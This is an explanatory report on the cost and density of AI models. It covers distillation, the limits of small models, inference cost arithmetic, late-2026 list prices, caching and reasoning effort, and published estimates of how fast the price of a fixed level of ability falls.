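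A problem with the reference model is that a newer model can get a high density just by training on more text. The reference model's loss depends on how much text it trains on, and that amount was set at 1 trillion tokens. Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

The Chinchilla formula suggests that this effect could be large. With the coefficients that Sardana and colleagues reprint (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a model of about 82 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion, so its density would be about 10 without any improvement in method. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has a lower loss than a reference model of any size trained on 1 trillion, so its density is undefined. These numbers are probably too extreme, because the formula overstates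 the value of extra text when the ratio of tokens to parameters is this high. But Xiao and colleagues themselves attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data.

Whether the improvement came from more text or better methods doesn't matter to someone who only wants to run a small model, but it does matter to anyone who takes the law as a measure of technical progress. In the example above, the small model needs about 1.5 times as much computing power to train as the 82-billion-parameter one, so extra text alone wouldn't reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability. Yet that requirement seems to have fallen quickly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* presents estimates that it falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The uncertainty is huge, with the post forecasting a 20-fold fall for the following year and giving an 80% interval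 from 2 to 200. Even the low end suggests that better methods or better data account for some of the rise in density.

Test scores are a weak point for both estimates. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers pretrain on material resembling the test questions, which raises a model's score and therefore its density. Their team also develops the MiniCPM models, one of which is among the densest in the study.

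### Distillation

Another way to get a good small model is to train it on the output of a large one. The developer has the large model, often called the teacher, solve many problems, and usually discards the bad solutions. The small model, or student, then learns to predict the teacher's solutions token by token, so it doesn't have to discover them by trial and error. A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which provides more information than the chosen token alone.

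Distillation can improve a model's scores substantially without making it larger. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model of the same size, which had learned from the much larger R1, scored 62%. Some of that gain comes from the distilled model writing out long reasoning before it answers. This extra text adds to the cost of each answer, so a small distilled model can save less money per answer than its size suggests.

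Distillation doesn't always produce a denser model. Xiao and colleagues compared several distilled or pruned models (pruning removes the less useful parts of a network) with the larger originals. Only Gemma 2 9B was denser than its original. The researchers suspect that the others had too little training after compression. These were base models from 2024, so the result may not apply to distilled reasoning models.

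Student models also depend on their teacher models. Epoch AI argues that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a laboratory catch up, and that the laboratory needs new algorithms or better data of its own to overtake the leaders.

### What small models lack

The clearest limit is factual knowledge, because a small model has less room to store it. A founding year that could be anything from 1500 to 2025 takes about 9 bits, and Li cites experiments in which models stored 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 4 billion parameters can hold at most one or two gigabytes of facts, and it also uses some of those parameters for language and reasoning. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, could hold 400 times as much.

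Li also tested whether the densing law applies to facts. If it did, scores on his questions about obscure facts should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month among models of the same size. Across 100 open-weight models, they rose by 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This result is more reliable than his size estimates for closed models, because the sizes of open-weight models are public. A small model can partly make up for its lack of factual knowledge by looking things up, as long as it has a search tool and can detect which facts it lacks.

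Other limits are harder to measure. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes heavily distilled models as more brittle and says they probably do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also predicts that below some size a model can't be a strong general agent, however good its teacher model is. These are judgments, and the article gives no minimum size. They seem plausible to me because an agent meets many situations its developers didn't foresee, and a benchmark tests only a few.

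### How far small and open models trail the frontier

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single gaming GPU matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

More recent comparisons cover open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by test. *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about 7 months on questions about assembling IKEA furniture from photos, and 6 to 7 months on hacking ability, which is closer to agent work. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of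 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. This would be expected if developers tune open models to the public tests, although the private tests may also measure different skills.

Open models can still do serious agent work. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had used published Firefox security fixes to build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

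Despite this evidence, small models may be more than a few months behind the frontier as agents. Epoch AI found that the best open model of any size trails by 6 to 7 months at hacking, and a model that fits on a gaming GPU probably trails by more. The leading open models are often huge, like Kimi K3, which Interconnects reported in third place on Artificial Analysis's index in July.

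## What it costs to run a model

People want small models mostly because they are cheaper to run, but "cost" can mean several things. The provider's cost is what a company spends on chips, electricity and buildings to produce a token. The price per token is what it charges its customers. The cost per task is what a customer pays for all the tokens the model reads or writes while doing a job, including those in failed attempts. Total spending also depends on how many tasks the customer runs. These amounts can move in opposite directions. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both cut their prices per token, while the value of the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents roughly quadrupled in about two months.

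### How a model produces a token

A model first reads the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chips can process thousands at once. For each token, the chips calculate numbers that later tokens will need and keep them in memory. These numbers are the stored context, which engineers call the KV cache. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before.

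A model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so it needs about 98 billion operations per token. Relating each token to the earlier text takes some additional operations, and their number grows with the length of the text.

Nvidia's B200 chip can do about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, enough in principle to generate 46,000 tokens. But it can read only about 8 terabytes a second from its memory. At one byte per parameter, reading 49 billion parameters takes 6 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 160 tokens a second. (This ignores that the whole model is too big for one chip.) The arithmetic for each token takes only 0.02 milliseconds, so a chip that served one user at a time would spend almost all its time waiting for memory.

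Batching lets one read of the parameters serve hundreds of users, though the chips still have to store and read each user's context separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router sends different users' tokens to different experts. A batch of a few hundred users therefore uses nearly every expert, and the chips read almost all of the model's parameters at each step. As a result, total size affects the cost of a token even though each token uses only a small part of the model.

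### The cost of a million tokens

Suppose a provider runs DeepSeek V4-Pro on 16 B200s. Together they have about 2.9 terabytes of memory and can read 128 terabytes a second. The parameters take up 1.6 terabytes, which leaves about 1.3 terabytes for stored context. Assume that each user's context takes 2 gigabytes, and that a chip costs $4 an hour to rent, or $64 for all 16. (Erdil assumed $3 for the older H200.) With B users in the batch,

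time per step = (1.6 terabytes + B × 2 gigabytes) / 128 terabytes per second,

and each step gives every user one token. With 512 users, a step takes 20.5 milliseconds. That comes to 49 tokens a second for each user and about 90 million an hour for the whole group, at a cost of 71 cents per million.

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
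| 128 | 69 | $2.01 |
| 256 | 61 | $1.15 |
| 512 | 49 | $0.71 |

Serving a quarter as many users makes the model 40% faster for each of them but almost triples the cost of a token. Longer prompts also raise the cost. If each user's context took 10 gigabytes instead of 2, only about 128 users would fit, and a million tokens would cost $3.12.

Real systems don't reach these speeds, because chips lose time passing data to each other and sit partly idle when demand is low. If the provider gets half the theoretical output with 512 users, the cost is $1.42 per million tokens. DeepSeek charged $3.48 at the model's launch in April 2026, about two and a half times as much.

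Processing input is much cheaper than generating output. A million input tokens take 9.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, which the 16 chips can do in 3.4 seconds at 40% of their peak speed, for about 6 cents. Long prompts would cost more because relating tokens to one another takes extra computation. DeepSeek's launch price for a million input tokens was $1.74, so the markup seems to be larger on input than on output.

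DeepSeek has also published operating figures for its earlier V3 and R1 models. On one day in early 2025, its chips processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. At $2 per chip-hour, the chips cost $87,072 for the day. Even if the entire cost is assigned to output, a million output tokens cost 52 cents, compared with R1's list price of $2.19. DeepSeek calculated that the day's tokens would have brought in $562,027 at R1's prices, but its actual income was much lower because many users paid less or nothing.

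Neither the calculation nor DeepSeek's figures include the cost of training the model or paying staff. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation for the leading closed models because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish active parameter counts. A high price could reflect a large model, a large profit margin or both. In September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol at half the promotional price of its predecessor and attributed the cut to lower costs from better caching and inference, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI expands GPT-6 lineup with cheaper Sol and Luna models*. Competition may have contributed too.

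### List prices in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now charge the same prices for ordinary input and output on their most capable general models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much. OpenAI also sells two cheaper models from slightly earlier releases, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna.

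| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | $5.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

All prices are in dollars per million tokens. OpenAI charges more for very long prompts (above 272,000 tokens for Astra), which makes sense given how much memory they take up.

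Customers can also pay more for speed. GPT-6.2 Astra's output price doubles to $80 in OpenAI's Fast mode. In Ultrafast mode, it is $120 until the end of February 2027 and $240 after that. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests if it has two hours to finish them and 40% off if it has eight. The extra time lets a provider fill its batches and use chips that would otherwise sit idle.

Anthropic's fast mode runs Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price. That is a much better deal than the table of batch sizes would suggest, so smaller batches probably don't fully explain the speedup. A provider can also speed up a model by spreading it over more chips, or by having a small model draft several tokens that the large one checks in a single pass.

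### Cached input

Agents resend their whole history every time they call the model, so most of the bill is for text the model has already read. Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of 20,000 tokens and makes 50 calls, each of which adds 3,000 tokens to the history, including 1,000 that the model wrote. The final call sends 167,000 tokens, but the 50 calls together send about 4.7 million, which cost $37.40 at Fable 5.2's ordinary input price. The 50,000 tokens of output cost $2.

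With caching, the provider keeps the context from the previous call and processes only what is new. Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to put text into the cache for five minutes, or $16 for an hour, and $0.20 per million each time the model reads it again. The agent's input then costs $2.57, and the whole job costs $4.57 instead of $39.40. The saving is smaller if the agent often waits for a slow program, because the cache may expire in the meantime.

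Artificial Analysis used 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens to run Fable 5.2 through the Intelligence Index, its collection of tests, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. That is about 100 tokens read for every one written. The input would cost about $226,000 at the ordinary price, but less than $6,000 at the price for rereading cached text. The output would cost about $11,000.

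In the earlier example of a four-hour programming job, the agent read 5 million tokens and wrote 200,000 for $60. At Fable 5.2's prices, with 95% of the input already in the cache, the same job costs about $11.50. If checking still costs $75, the agent needs to succeed 14% of the time to break even, compared with 22.5% before.

The main price per token doesn't show these savings. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it kept the price at $10 and $50 but charged 75% less for cached input, which is text the model has already processed. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) predicted that this would make long-running agents cheaper. In November OpenAI cut Astra's ordinary prices by 20% and its price for cached input by 60%.

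### Reasoning settings

OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max. The price per token is the same at every level, but the model writes far more tokens at the higher ones.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 wrote 11 times as many tokens at max effort as at low, and that its score on the index rose from 58 to 66. Going from the second-highest setting, xhigh, to max added only one of those eight points and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

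More effort can even make the result worse. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports Anthropic's own results on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's changes to a program are good enough for the project to accept. Fable 5.2 scored lower at max effort than at xhigh, and cost an average of $44.70 per task at max, compared with $6.72 at high. Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token, needed max effort and $12.82 per task to match Fable's score at high effort. According to Zvi, Anthropic advises using Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most work and considering a bigger model before turning the effort up to max.

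A cheaper model can perform better than a more expensive one. The Decoder reports that on a test of office work, Opus 5 at high effort cost $10.41 per task and beat Fable 5, which cost $22.30.

### Why a task can cost more when tokens cost less

If a new model uses twice as many tokens as the old one, its price per token has to halve to keep the cost of a task the same. Claude Sonnet 5 used more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 but had the same standard rates of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* reports that the average cost of a task on the Intelligence Index rose from about $1.20 with Sonnet 4.6 to $2.29 with Sonnet 5. At max effort, Sonnet 5 wrote about 40% more tokens per task, and some office-work tests took about three times as many model calls. Sonnet 5 also cost more per task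 than Opus 4.8, which averaged $1.97 although its price per token was two-thirds higher.

The Decoder calls this a hidden price increase. That seems only partly fair, because Sonnet 5 also scored six points higher and customers could choose a lower effort setting. The complaint is stronger for Opus 4.7, whose new tokenizer split the same text into about 30% more tokens while the price per token stayed the same.

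Fable 5.1 became more expensive per task despite the cheaper cache. At max effort a task cost $3.76, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5, because the new model wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. Without the cut in the cache price, it would have cost about $5.16. *The Price of Progress*, a study of benchmark costs, finds the same pattern more widely: *The Price of Progress* (2025) concludes that larger models and longer reasoning have offset the fall in unit prices, and sometimes more than offset it, for developers and users who want the highest performance. (The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly.)

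Failed attempts add to the cost as well. Suppose an attempt costs c, checking it costs k, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If the customer keeps trying until the agent succeeds, the expected cost is

(c + k) / p.

Without checking, a cheap model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs an average of $10 per success. A model that costs $6 per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time averages $8. If a person spends $20 worth of time checking each attempt, these figures rise to $110 and about $35. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. This makes the cheap model look better than it is, because an agent that has failed at a job once is more likely to fail at it again. Brockman has made a similar argument for judging models by their price per task. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he said that token pricing "doesn't make any sense", according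 to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*.

Running agents in parallel can finish a job sooner, but the customer pays for all of them. Zvi reports that a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents wrote a complete machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. On the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 at max effort takes 44 minutes and costs $26.54 per task, or about $36 an hour. If the agents used tokens at the same rate, the proof would have cost around $1.1 million at list prices. The true cost could be very different, because agents in a team may spend much of their time waiting for one another.

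The cost of a task can also fall faster than the price of a token. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 36% less per task on the index than GPT-6 Astra, while its ordinary token prices are only 20% lower. The rest of the saving comes from cheaper cached input and using fewer tokens. In OpenAI's own test of long professional projects, for example, the new model produced 22% fewer tokens than the old one.

### How GPT-6.2 Astra compares with Fable 5.2

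OpenAI's November 2026 launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of multi-step professional assignments, at 5% of the cost. Both models have the same ordinary token prices, so a twentyfold difference in cost would have to come almost entirely from how many tokens they used.

However, OpenAI ran Astra at xhigh effort and Fable at max, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers only 113 because the test's leaderboard excluded nine that involved a fallback model. The score gives partial credit for unfinished work, and the costs are estimates.

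OpenAI's claim is about Fable at max effort, its most expensive setting, which Anthropic doesn't recommend for most work. In Anthropic's FrontierCode tests, Fable cost 6.7 times as much at max effort as at high effort. If the ratio were the same on Agents' Last Exam, Fable at high effort would cost about three times as much as Astra, although Fable's score might also change.

Artificial Analysis independently compares models' running costs, with each model at its highest effort. It adds up the cost of ordinary input, cached input, reasoning and answers, then takes a weighted average over nine tests. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives the results for OpenAI's models.

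| Model | Index score | Input / output price | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $8 / $40 | $26.54 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | $8 / $40 | $4.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | $10 / $50 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | $2 / $10 | $1.01 |

Here Astra costs 15% as much as Fable and scores three points lower. OpenAI is right that Astra is cheaper, but the size of its advantage depends on the test. On Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, OpenAI reports that Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable at about a sixth of the cost. Sol may be better value for many customers. It matches GPT-6 Astra's score at a sixth of the cost per task, and OpenAI says it came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode at about a fifth of the cost.

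These costs are per task attempted, whether or not the model succeeded, and they don't include the time people spend checking the results. They also can't be compared across versions of the index, because Artificial Analysis changes the tests. Fable 5.1 scored 66 at max effort in early September but only 53 on version 4.3 of the index. For the same reason, the costs of $3.76 for Fable 5.1 and $26.54 for Fable 5.2 don't show that the newer model is seven times as expensive to use.

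### What OpenAI's researchers spend

OpenAI values its researchers' use of coding agents at the prices it charges customers. OpenAI (2026) gave the first figures for mid-August. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the October figures alongside those for September.

| Daily use per researcher, at list prices | Mid-August | September | October |
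|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

Over a year of 250 working days, the October median would come to $600,000 and the 90th percentile to $5.75 million. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reported in early October that the researchers' spending had recently been doubling about every month. From September to October, the median rose by less than 100% and the 90th percentile by 105%.

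Much of the increase comes from running more agents for longer. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least 4 agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Total agent running time per researcher per day had grown from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. Some of the increase in dollars may come from researchers switching to more expensive models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol at its promotional price, so a researcher who switched from Sol to Astra could more than double the dollar figure without using more tokens.

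OpenAI doesn't pay list prices to run its own models. If its costs were about 40% of the list price, as in the DeepSeek example, the median researcher's agents would cost it around $1,000 a day. But when chips are scarce, OpenAI could have sold the computing time its researchers use, and the lost revenue may be closer to the full $2,400 a day. These figures don't show how much an ordinary company would buy at these prices, because OpenAI's researchers don't pay the bill and their employer has an unusual amount of computing power.

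## How fast a fixed level of ability gets cheaper

Running the best model can cost more each year, but a customer who is happy with last year's quality can usually get it for much less this year. The price of a fixed ability is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a chosen benchmark score. Published estimates of how fast it falls range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. They differ mostly because researchers follow different models and scores over different months, and because some price a token while others price a whole test.

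### How to calculate the rate

Epoch AI's 2025 study of inference prices shows the usual method. The researchers choose a score and go through the models in order of release. They keep a model if it reaches the score at a lower price than every earlier model that did so. Then they fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price,

log₁₀ P = a − b·t,

where P is the price and t is the date in years. The price falls by a factor of 10^b a year.

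One of their thresholds is GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. Each of these models was the cheapest to reach that score when it came out. Prices are per million tokens, three-quarters of them input.

| Date | Model | Score | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
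| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell about 310-fold in 21 months. That is 27-fold a year, calculated from only the first and last prices. The fitted line, which uses all six prices, gives 40-fold a year.

These prices don't fit a straight line well. The price dropped from $6.00 to $0.13 between late February and early May 2024, then hardly moved for seven months. The threshold is also low, since guessing gets 25%. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its scores on this test at around 3 points, so Claude 3 Haiku, which scored exactly 33%, could easily have fallen below the threshold.

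### Why the published rates differ so much

Epoch AI repeated the calculation for six benchmarks and many thresholds. The price decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

The 900-fold rate is for matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond, and it is fitted to only four prices. The cheapest model at that level cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and $0.12 in December, a 63-fold fall in seven months. Extending the fitted line to a full year gives the 900-fold figure. If prices had kept falling that fast, a million tokens at that level would have cost about a hundredth of a cent by the end of 2025.

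The slowest rates, around ninefold, are for the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model was already cheap at its release in March 2023, at $2 per million tokens, so its price had less room to fall. The rate also depends on the period measured. Excluding all prices from before 2024 raises the median from 50-fold to 200-fold.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published a better-known estimate, that prices fall tenfold a year. *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024) tracked the price of the cheapest model scoring at least 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. That price was $60 per million tokens in November 2021, when only GPT-3 could reach that score, and $0.06 three years later. For a score of 83, the price fell 62-fold between March 2023 and November 2024, or about 12-fold a year.

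The two studies agree where they measure the same thing. In Epoch AI's data, the price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU fell from $60 to $0.07 in just under three years, also about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's median is higher because it includes many harder tests and thresholds that models first reached in 2023 and 2024. Appenzeller considered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and warned that developers can train a model on MMLU questions, deliberately or by accident.

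### Pricing a whole benchmark run

Both of those studies measure the price per token, so they miss any change in how many tokens a model needs. Epoch AI left out reasoning models for that reason. *The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT, includes them by measuring the cost of running the whole benchmark.

The study collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website, using the cheapest provider of each model. It multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests, and counted each price change as a new observation. The tests were GPQA Diamond, with 138 observations of 93 models; a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, with only 21 observations.

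Instead of following one score at a time, the researchers fitted one equation to all the scores on a test:

log(price of run) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t.

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where an extra point is harder to gain. β₂ is the yearly change in the log price of a given score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year.

The main estimates use only frontier models, which here means those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The table shows the yearly reduction factor, with 90% intervals.

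| Test | Frontier models | Open-weight frontier models | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few models | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) |

The researchers summarise the results as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price each year. That is reasonable for science and mathematics questions, but the software estimate is very uncertain, with an interval that runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost half. The rate also depends on the level of ability. Prices fell 31-fold a year among models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

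Gundlach's team gives three reasons for finding slower declines than Epoch AI: they account for the number of tokens used, they have data on far more models, and they leave out the early period, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The last reason doesn't fit well with Epoch AI's finding that prices fell fastest in 2024, since the team's data covers most of that year. If the choice of period matters, it is probably because the decline slowed in 2025. Accounting for tokens can make a large difference, even without reasoning models. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level on GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI found that the price per token fell 400-fold per year, while the cost of running the test fell 200-fold per year.

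### What made the same ability cheaper

Appenzeller lists several causes, including cheaper chips, lower-precision arithmetic, better software, smaller models and competition between providers. *The Price of Progress* estimates how much is due to competition, to hardware, and to everything else, which it calls algorithmic progress.

The estimate relies on open-weight models. Any company can host one, so providers shouldn't be able to charge much more than their costs, and falling prices should mostly reflect falling costs. The researchers attribute the faster price decline among closed models to shrinking profit margins. They then divide the open-weight rate by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, assuming that a given amount of computation costs 30% less each year (1/0.7 = 1.43). That leaves a decline of about 3.2-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 3.3-fold on the mock AIME.

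| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The competition row shows the rate for all frontier models divided by the rate for open-weight ones. This ratio differs a lot between the two tests, so the effect of competition is much less certain than it would look from a single average.

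The hardware divisor of 1.43 may be slightly off. Its source is the Epoch AI article "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", and a 30% improvement would make the divisor 1.3. Epoch AI more recently estimated the improvement at 49% a year since 2023. Dividing by 1.3 leaves about 3.6-fold for algorithms and dividing by 1.49 leaves 3.1-fold, so the conclusion barely changes.

The choice of models matters more. Across all open-weight models, not just those on the frontier, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the improvement from hardware alone. The researchers suspect that many developers were aiming for something else, such as speed. The threefold yearly gain therefore describes the best open models, and it combines many changes, including better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs.

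### The cost of a correct answer

A customer usually cares about what a correct answer costs. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) calls this amount the cost-of-pass and calculates it as c / p, the earlier formula for repeated attempts without the cost of checking. If a model never solves a problem, its cost-of-pass for that problem is infinite, so the paper includes a human expert among the options, takes the cheapest option for each problem, and averages these costs over the whole test.

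For example, suppose a test has ten problems and an expert charges $15 to solve each one. A model solves eight of them for 5 cents each but never solves the other two, so the expert has to. The average cost per problem is ($0.40 + $30) / 10 = $3.04. If a new model solves one of those two for 10 cents, the average drops by about half, to $1.55, even though the eight problems the old model could solve are no cheaper.

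This explains some of the large falls that Erol and colleagues report. On problems from the 2024 AIME, with an expert available, the average cost was $14.01 using GPT-4o and $2.03 using o3-mini. For complex quantitative problems, the cost roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. An employer might find this measure more useful than the price of a fixed score, because it includes the savings when a model takes over work that used to need an expert. But it depends on what experts cost, and it assumes that they are almost always right.

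### Cheap tiers and flagship models

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models by price instead of ability. Economy models cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, mid-tier models $0.50 to $5, and flagship models more than $5. Du fits an exponential decline to 62 prices from 2020 to 2026.

| Tier | Time for the price to halve | Yearly factor | Variation the trend explains |
|---|---|---|---|
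| Economy | 1.10 years | 1.9 | 19% |
| Mid | 1.55 years | 1.6 | 31% |
| Flagship | 3.59 years | 1.2 | 3% |

Du concludes that prices decline exponentially in the two cheaper tiers but not for flagship models. Even in the cheaper tiers, the trend explains less than a third of the variation in prices.

These rates are much slower than the others because the models in each tier keep getting better. If a model's price drops far enough, it leaves its tier, so the tier's average excludes much of the fall. Du also applies the tier boundaries loosely, listing GPT-4 as a flagship model but using its $30 price as the start of the mid-tier example.

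The flagship result does fit other evidence. Appenzeller noticed in 2024 that OpenAI's o1 cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch. Developers tend to charge about as much for each new top model as they did for the last one, or more. Reasoning models also use more tokens, and *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at high effort on the ARC-AGI reasoning test.

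### Does longer reasoning leave a lasting cost?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks the rising cost of the best results is a serious problem for AI companies and their customers. He begins by asking where the gains from reasoning models came from. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he compares Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumes was its starting point.

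Reinforcement learning could have helped by making the model better at a given answer length or by letting it make good use of longer answers. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Sonnet 3.7 scored 6 points higher than the older model when both wrote equally long answers. Letting Sonnet 3.7 write up to 30 times as much added another 28 points. Longer answers therefore produced 82% of the gain on that test. Ord puts their share at 63% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on the mock AIME.

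Longer answers, unlike training, cost money at every use. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord uses two charts that OpenAI published with o1 to examine whether more reinforcement learning could replace the extra tokens. Using 100 times as much computing power for answers raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. With about half the gain from each 100-fold increase, going from 20% to 80% would take 100², or 10,000, times as much computing power for training.

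Increases of that size added little to the total computing power used for training at first, because developers used so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much computing power as pretraining, a tenfold increase in it raises the total by about 9%. Once it takes as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expects that developers will soon be unable to keep making such large increases and will rely on longer answers for further gains.

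Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) then looks for the effect on agents by dividing the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon by the hours a person would need. Using a METR chart, he estimates that GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and that o3 went from $40 at its cheapest to $350 at its full time horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per human hour. If this continues, agents will be able to do long tasks well before it makes financial sense to use them for those tasks.

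Ord notes that the chart covers few models and that METR's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were only estimates. He thinks the true costs could be several times lower, so his comparison with human wages is uncertain.

Jean-Stanislas Denain replied for Epoch AI in February 2026. He agrees that many new abilities come from longer outputs and can be expensive at first. His main objection is that the expense doesn't last. All the agents in Ord's cost comparison were among the best available when they came out, so the comparison doesn't show what the same task costs a year later.

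Denain's example is FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Denain estimates very roughly that costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year. At tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

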